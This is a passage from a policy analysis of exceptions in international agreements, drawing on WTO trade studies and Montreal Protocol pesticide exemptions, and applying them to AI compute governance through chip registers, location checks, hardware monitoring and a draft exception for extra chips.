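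This supports Rosendorff and Milner's argument, but some doubts remain. The correction depends on assumptions about what drives each decision, and the data can't fully confirm them. Countries with a working antidumping office may also have better trade ministries in general. And because an antidumping duty is itself a barrier to trade, a country could lower its ordinary tariffs and replace some of the protection with these duties. Its tariffs alone would then overstate how open its trade policy had become.

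The second study started from a 2002 working paper in which the economist Andrew Rose reported that members of the WTO and its predecessor, the GATT, did not seem to trade much more than non-members. Arvind Subramanian and Shang-Jin Wei suspected that Rose had averaged together members with very different obligations. Industrial countries had negotiated large tariff cuts with one another, while developing countries had mostly received lighter terms. Even today, India's tariff ceilings average around 50%, roughly three times what it charges, so it could double most of its tariffs and still comply.

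They studied imports between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000 using a *gravity model*, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. They also allowed for how open each country was to the rest of the world, which Rose had not fully done.

Subramanian and Wei (2003), in *The WTO promotes trade, strongly but unevenly*, estimated that WTO membership had raised industrial countries' imports by an amount equal to about 44% of world trade. They found no such effect for developing countries in general, but those that joined after the Uruguay Round of negotiations, which ended in 1994 and required more of new members, did import more. The effect was weak in sectors where rich countries had kept their own trade barriers, such as food and clothing.

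The version Subramanian and Wei published in 2007 put the total effect at about 120% of world trade. This was nearly triple the estimate in their earlier draft, which shows that the result depends heavily on how the model is built. Theo Eicher and Christian Henn objected in 2011 that Subramanian and Wei had not controlled for lasting ties between pairs of countries, such as a shared history that leads them to trade with each other and also to join the WTO. When Eicher and Henn added those controls and estimated a separate effect for each regional trade agreement, they found that the WTO effect disappeared.

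The pattern across members is therefore more believable than the size of the effect, though Eicher and Henn's result weakens the evidence for both. If Subramanian and Wei are right, states with light duties contributed little to the system's main purpose. But their exemptions didn't stop the industrial countries from cutting tariffs among themselves over several decades. The two studies are also compatible, because antidumping is a limited right that any member can use after an investigation, while the developing countries' terms exempted a whole class of members from much of the bargain.

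### From tariffs to safety rules

Trade rules can usually allow exceptions without much harm. If India keeps a high tariff on cars, carmakers elsewhere lose some sales, but other countries can still trade with one another and can retaliate with tariffs of their own. India can also reverse its policy the next year.

If one member of an incident-reporting scheme is exempt, the others lose its reports but still receive everyone else's. The same applies to sharing computing time or test methods. In these areas, the total benefit is the sum of what each state contributes, as the worked example assumes, so the trade evidence is a reasonable but rough guide.

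It is a much worse guide where one breach can harm everyone. Suppose each state's safety depends on the least compliant of the ten. Each gets a benefit of 10 if everyone complies fully, 5 if the weakest complies by half, and 0 if one state stays out. If one state is allowed to comply by half and the other nine comply fully, each of the nine is left with 5 − 3 = 2. They could all drop to half compliance without making anyone less safe, and each would then be left with 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, so a single exception removes their reason to do more than half.

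The bargaining also changes, because the tenth state would now get −2 inside on full terms and −6 outside, since staying out would endanger it along with everyone else. Its threat to stay out would therefore be a bluff, and the others should refuse to give it half terms. But a government that thinks the risk is exaggerated would still expect to do better outside, so its threat would be genuine.

A rule against releasing models that help people make biological weapons is close to this second case. If a developer in an exempt country publishes such a model, anyone can copy it, and the other nine states' restraint provides little protection. Limits on large training runs fall between the two cases, since each extra project adds to the risk but only some would produce something dangerous.

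Escape clauses are also harder to apply to AI agreements. In Rosendorff and Milner's account, a government pays to suspend a rule and later returns to it, with the damage mostly undone. A government might safely suspend incident reports for three months during a war. But if it suspended a ban on releasing dangerous models for even a day, copies of any model released that day could not be recalled, whatever the government later paid.

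## Conditions, expiry dates and inspections that limit an exception

In the worked example of ten states, one exception left everyone better off, and each copy of it made the others worse off. Negotiators in other fields have tried to keep a justified exception from spreading by attaching limits to it:

- *Published criteria* tell every member what it would have to show to get the same terms.
- *A decision by the other members* stops the applicant from judging its own case.
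- *A price or a matching duty*, like the comparable export controls that Congress required under AUKUS, discourages states that don't really need the exception.
- *A cap* limits how much the exception can cover.
- *Inspection* lets the others check how the holder uses it.
- *An expiry date* makes the holder argue its case again.
- *Withdrawal on breach* ends the exception early if the holder breaks its terms.

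Pakistan's aid waiver had an expiry date and required a yearly certificate, but the politicians who applied these conditions wanted the aid to continue. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has limited exceptions better, partly because outside experts reviewed the requests for them.

### Later deadlines for developing countries

The Montreal Protocol gives developing countries about ten years longer than rich ones to phase out the chemicals it controls. To qualify, a developing country had to consume less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the first chemicals the treaty controlled, mainly the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had to give up CFCs by 1996 and qualifying countries by 2010. For the pesticide methyl bromide, the deadlines were 2005 and 2015.

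Developing countries also measure their cuts in methyl bromide from their average for 1995 to 1998, according to *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which provides the treaty's secretariat. Rich countries measured theirs from 1991, so a developing country whose farmers were using more each year got a higher allowance as well as more time.

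Nobody tests these countries again as they grow richer, and South Korea and Singapore still count as developing under the protocol. This matters less because each extension ends on a fixed date. Rich countries also pay into a fund that helps the others switch to substitutes. By the 2015 deadline, developing countries had replaced 91.5% of the methyl bromide uses that the treaty controls, largely through projects that the fund, other donors or their own governments paid for. That figure comes from *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), a report by the treaty's expert body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel.

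### Yearly exemptions for methyl bromide

Farmers pump methyl bromide into the soil to kill pests and weeds before planting crops such as strawberries. Some had no good substitute when the deadline came, so the members allow exemptions for "critical uses", normally for one year at a time. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Critical Use Exemption Information* gives the two main tests. Losing the pesticide must cause a significant market disruption, and the user must have no feasible substitute that is acceptable for health and the environment. The applicant must also show that it is working on substitutes, and it may produce or import more methyl bromide only if existing stocks can't meet the need.

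Canada's request for 2025 shows the procedure:

1. In January 2024 the Canadian government nominated 2.85 tonnes for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. The province did not accept the main substitutes because of concerns about groundwater.
2. A committee of specialists from the expert panel questioned Canada and met in March. It can recommend all, part or none of a request, or reply that it cannot assess it. It provisionally recommended the full amount.
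3. The panel issued a further report in August, and the members approved the 2.85 tonnes at their annual meeting that autumn.
4. Canada then had to license the use, subtract any available stocks and report back by the following February.

UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/8* records the members' approval and Canada's commitment not to request an exemption for 2026. UNEP's *Critical-use exemptions approved by Meetings of the Parties* lists no later exemption, so this was probably the last, twenty years after the rich countries' deadline.

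Prince Edward Island also shows a weakness in the criteria, which let a government make its own farmers eligible by banning the substitutes. In 2004 the committee reported that it had recommended approving a substantial number of requests because national or local rules did not permit substitutes that were otherwise available.

### The dispute over American requests

The members failed to settle the first exemptions in 2003 and held a special meeting in Montreal in March 2004. The United States eventually asked for 10,754 tonnes for 2005, more than half of what all rich countries requested. It also wanted exemptions lasting several years. The expert panel warned that longer exemptions might discourage farmers from adopting substitutes, and the members kept them to one year, according to UNEP's *Report of the First Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2004).

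The California strawberry growers' representative told the meeting that the committee had recommended too little and asked for 1,542 tonnes. The committee's co-chair, Jonathan Banks, at first seemed to agree. The European Community objected that this was unfair to countries with no representative there to make a similar request. Banks then explained that he had not endorsed the figure and that the committee could not change its recommendations during a meeting, so the growers had to wait for the next review.

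The United States still got most of what it wanted. The members approved 9,553 tonnes for 2005, which EPA puts at 37% of the American baseline. The treaty had limited rich countries to 30% of their baselines in 2003 and 2004, so the exemption for the first year of the ban was higher than the previous year's limit. However, the members set a lower limit on what a country could newly produce or import than on what it could use, and required it to take the difference from stocks. The United States acquired 7,613 tonnes in 2005, or about 30% of its baseline.

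It is hard to see why American farmers needed even that much. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the whole exemption for 2005. Some of this may have been unavailable, since stocks are private property and owners may hold them for other permitted uses, as the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel points out. But the members could not check this properly, because the company figures appeared on the EPA's website only in September 2006 and the United States did not report how much had been available for critical uses in 2005.

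The exemptions also made some developing countries less willing to accept stricter limits. The European Community wanted developing countries to accept extra cuts before 2015, but several refused to commit until they knew how much rich countries would exempt. UNEP reports that they argued they could not persuade their own farmers to give up the pesticide faster while farmers elsewhere were using more. The meeting postponed the question, and developing countries never accepted the extra binding cuts. Many still reduced their use early through projects that the fund supported, so the American exemption kept a stricter rule out of the treaty but probably had much less effect on actual pesticide use.

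### How the exemptions shrank

| Year | United States | Other rich countries | Developing countries | Total approved, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 6,497 | Not yet needed | 16,050 |
| 2008 | 5,356 | 1,634 | Not yet needed | 6,990 |
| 2011 | 2,055 | 288 | Not yet needed | 2,343 |
| 2014 | 442 | 41 | Not yet needed | 484 |
| 2015 | 377 | 35 | 333 | 745 |
| 2017 | 0 | 35 | 255 | 290 |
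| 2020 | 0 | 34 | 55 | 89 |
| 2023 | 0 | 34 | 19 | 53 |
| 2025 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Most of this fall happened because governments asked for less. For 2005 the members approved 86% of what the rich countries requested and 89% of what the United States requested. Over the next ten years the rich countries' requests fell by 98%. Governments had to submit new evidence every year and, from 2006, a plan for ending the use, which probably encouraged smaller requests, though substitutes were also improving. Some farmers were using old stocks, so the tonnages overstate how quickly farming changed.

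Some exemptions did not shrink under yearly review. Australia's stayed at around 30 tonnes from 2014 to 2023, and Canada's was exactly 5.261 tonnes in each year from 2015 to 2020. According to UNEP, Australia, Canada and South Africa were the only countries that still had exemptions in 2023.

According to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, only countries that apply for exemptions have to report their stocks. A country that stops applying can therefore stop reporting while it still has pesticide in storage, and the panel thinks about 1,000 tonnes may be unreported.

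### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration found that global emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, even though governments were reporting almost no production. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using it. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

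Detection failed because the protocol relies on governments' own figures and has no international inspectors, so any production that a factory hid from Beijing was also missing from China's reports. Scientists took about five years to notice the rise in emissions, and they could not locate all of it because few monitoring stations were in the right places. After they published their findings, China tightened enforcement, and emissions from the region fell back by 2019.

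The unequal deadlines did little to cause this directly. China's extra time for CFCs ran out in 2010, so the factories were breaking the same ban that applied in Germany or the United States. China's later deadline may have contributed indirectly, because its CFC industry had closed more recently than Europe's and the know-how was still there. The foam makers seem to have used CFC-11 mainly to save money. They said it was cheaper than the permitted alternatives, one of which came under tighter limits from 2013.

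The members are still trying to improve detection. In November 2025 they set aside $100,000 for work on possible new monitoring sites and asked their experts to analyse a gap between reported and measured emissions of another gas, HFC-23, according to UNEP's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025).

### Waivers and self-declared status in world trade

A member of the World Trade Organization can ask for a waiver of a rule. Three-quarters of the members must approve, although in practice they look for consensus. The decision has to state the exceptional circumstances, the conditions and an end date. If the waiver lasts longer than a year, the members review it annually and can extend, change or end it.

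The end date became compulsory after a waiver without one lasted 40 years. The members of the GATT gave the United States that waiver in 1955 for its limits on farm imports. The United States reported on it every year and other governments complained, but it stayed in force until the WTO replaced the old system in 1995. Annual review achieved little because the waiver continued without needing renewal.

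Governments declare their own developing-country status in the WTO, and that status has almost none of these limits. No published test or vote of the members decides whether a declaration is correct. The poorest countries are treated differently because the WTO accepts the United Nations' list of least developed countries, which a UN committee reviews every three years using figures on income, health, education and economic vulnerability.

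A country that declares its own status gives it up only when it chooses to. South Korea said in 2019, under American pressure, that it would not claim special treatment in future negotiations. China promised in September 2025 to seek no new special treatment, but it kept its developing-country status and existing terms. The promise therefore changed little at first, and other WTO members had no formal way to require it or make it permanent.

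### Pesticide runs out, but chips remain

An AI agreement with several members could use all seven limits. A supplier acting under its own law could use most of them, though without a vote by other countries. The United States has set an expiry date for G42's exemption but has not set a clear test for renewing it.

A fee would be hard to set, because an amount high enough to deter Kenya from making a weak claim would hardly affect the UAE. A duty tied to the exception, such as letting other members' experts test the models built with the extra chips, might be fairer, because a rich government couldn't pay to avoid it.

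Expiry dates also work differently for chips. A farmer uses up the pesticide, so little is left when an exemption ends, but a data centre still has its chips. Members could rent out computing time instead, but a state that asks for more compute often wants its own machines. If it gets them, the other members need a way to check where the chips are and how they are used.

### What the others could check, and how soon

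In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to monitor or control chips. "Near-term" on his scale means that a method needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

| Check | What other members could verify | Readiness in April 2026 | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | How many chips the state received and who holds them | Near-term | Unregistered chips, and what any chip is doing |
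| Location check by software | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term | Who is using it from abroad |
| Cloud companies' records | How much computing each customer used | Usable now | Machines a government runs itself |
| Visits by inspectors | Whether the declared chips are there | Usable now | What happens between visits |
| Tamper-resistant meter in the chip | How many calculations it has done | Needs research and development | What the resulting model can do |
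| Chip that enforces a limit | That it did not exceed the limit | Needs research and development | Work on other chips |

A register would give each chip an identity and follow it from the factory to the scrapyard, so that inspectors could compare the chips delivered to a favoured state with those in its data centres. Such a register is feasible because fewer than two dozen plants could make the most advanced types of chip in 2023. The MIRI draft would track new chips and also locate existing ones, which a register that began with new sales would miss.

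A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a coded message from a trusted server. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip in the UAE that replies to a server in Abu Dhabi within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 km. A reply from Beijing, about 6,000 km away, would take at least 40 milliseconds. Real networks are slower than light, which makes the estimate less precise but can't make a distant chip look close. However, Iran's coast is about 240 km from Abu Dhabi, so this server alone could not rule out that someone had taken the chip there. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

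It is harder to tell what a chip is doing. In one set of tests, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to disguise the training. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its calculations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner with access to the chip's basic software might be able to alter them.

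*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger system, which would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. The second processor could certify that a model used less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount or how the developer trained the model. It could also stop a run that exceeded the limit. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the chip.

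States would have to trust the device itself. A favoured state might suspect that an American design contained a hidden off-switch, and the United States might suspect that the state had found a way around the device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes one answer, which is to put two processors in each case, one from each of two rival groups of countries. The device would lock if their results differed. This would cost more, and the countries would still need to agree on the case around both processors and watch the factories that made them.

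In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues hope to use such tools to halt dangerous training worldwide. They argue that credible methods already exist but admit that some, especially changes to the chips, are not ready. Ansari is more cautious, and his ratings support his caution. He cites an estimate that chip-level controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and then 4 more years to spread widely. If serious work had begun in April 2026, the controls would be widespread some time between late 2031 and 2034.

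Many governments would refuse chips that another country could switch off remotely, especially after the American order of June 2026. Engineering can't remove this political objection. Requiring several countries to agree before anyone disabled a chip would help, but Ansari found no detailed design for such an arrangement.

Even perfect devices would show only what happened on the chips that carried them. They could not reveal an unregistered data centre or whether a model's users meant harm.

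### A draft exception for extra compute

Suppose ten members each have a quota of 50,000 H100-class chips, and one wants 10,000 more to run AI models for its public hospitals. An exception using only checks that are available now, or nearly so, might have six terms:

1. *Amount. The member may hold 10,000 chips above its quota, in two deliveries of 5,000. All such exceptions together may not exceed 5% of the members' combined quotas.* The cap comes to 25,000 chips, so two requests of this size would fit and a third would not. Members that applied later would complain that the places had gone to whoever asked first.

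2. *Purpose. The extra chips may only run models for public hospitals and may not train new ones.* The other members would object that the hospitals may already be using some of the original 50,000 chips. If that work moved to the new machines, the old ones would be free for anything, including training. To prevent this, the purpose limit would have to cover part of the original quota too, which the applicant would resist.

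3. *Evidence. The member registers every chip, allows daily location checks, hands over usage records each month and admits inspectors at short notice.* The hospitals would worry about patients' data and the government about its secrets. The records might also come too late. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s can do 10²⁵ calculations, the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk, in about 24 days.

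4. *Reviewer. A panel of engineers publishes a recommendation, and three-quarters of the other members must approve it. No engineer may come from the applicant or work for a company that would gain from the decision.* That would exclude many of the best-qualified people. The United States would probably also insist on its own export licence, so the applicant could win the vote and still not get the chips.

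5. *End date. The exception ends two years after the first delivery, and renewal needs a new application. Any chips the member keeps then count towards its ordinary quota.* The health ministry would say that it can't plan hospital services around a two-year permission. Members worried about safety would reply that the chips will still work after the two years, whatever the agreement counts them as.

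6. *Breach. If the panel finds that the member misused the chips, it loses any delivery still to come, and its next quota falls by twice the number of chips misused. It has 30 days to answer the finding first, and deliveries stop in the meantime.* The applicant would object that patients would suffer for an official's decision. The other members would find the penalty too weak once both deliveries had arrived, particularly if the applicant could buy its next chips from someone else. A government that intended to cheat would therefore do best to behave well until it had the second 5,000.
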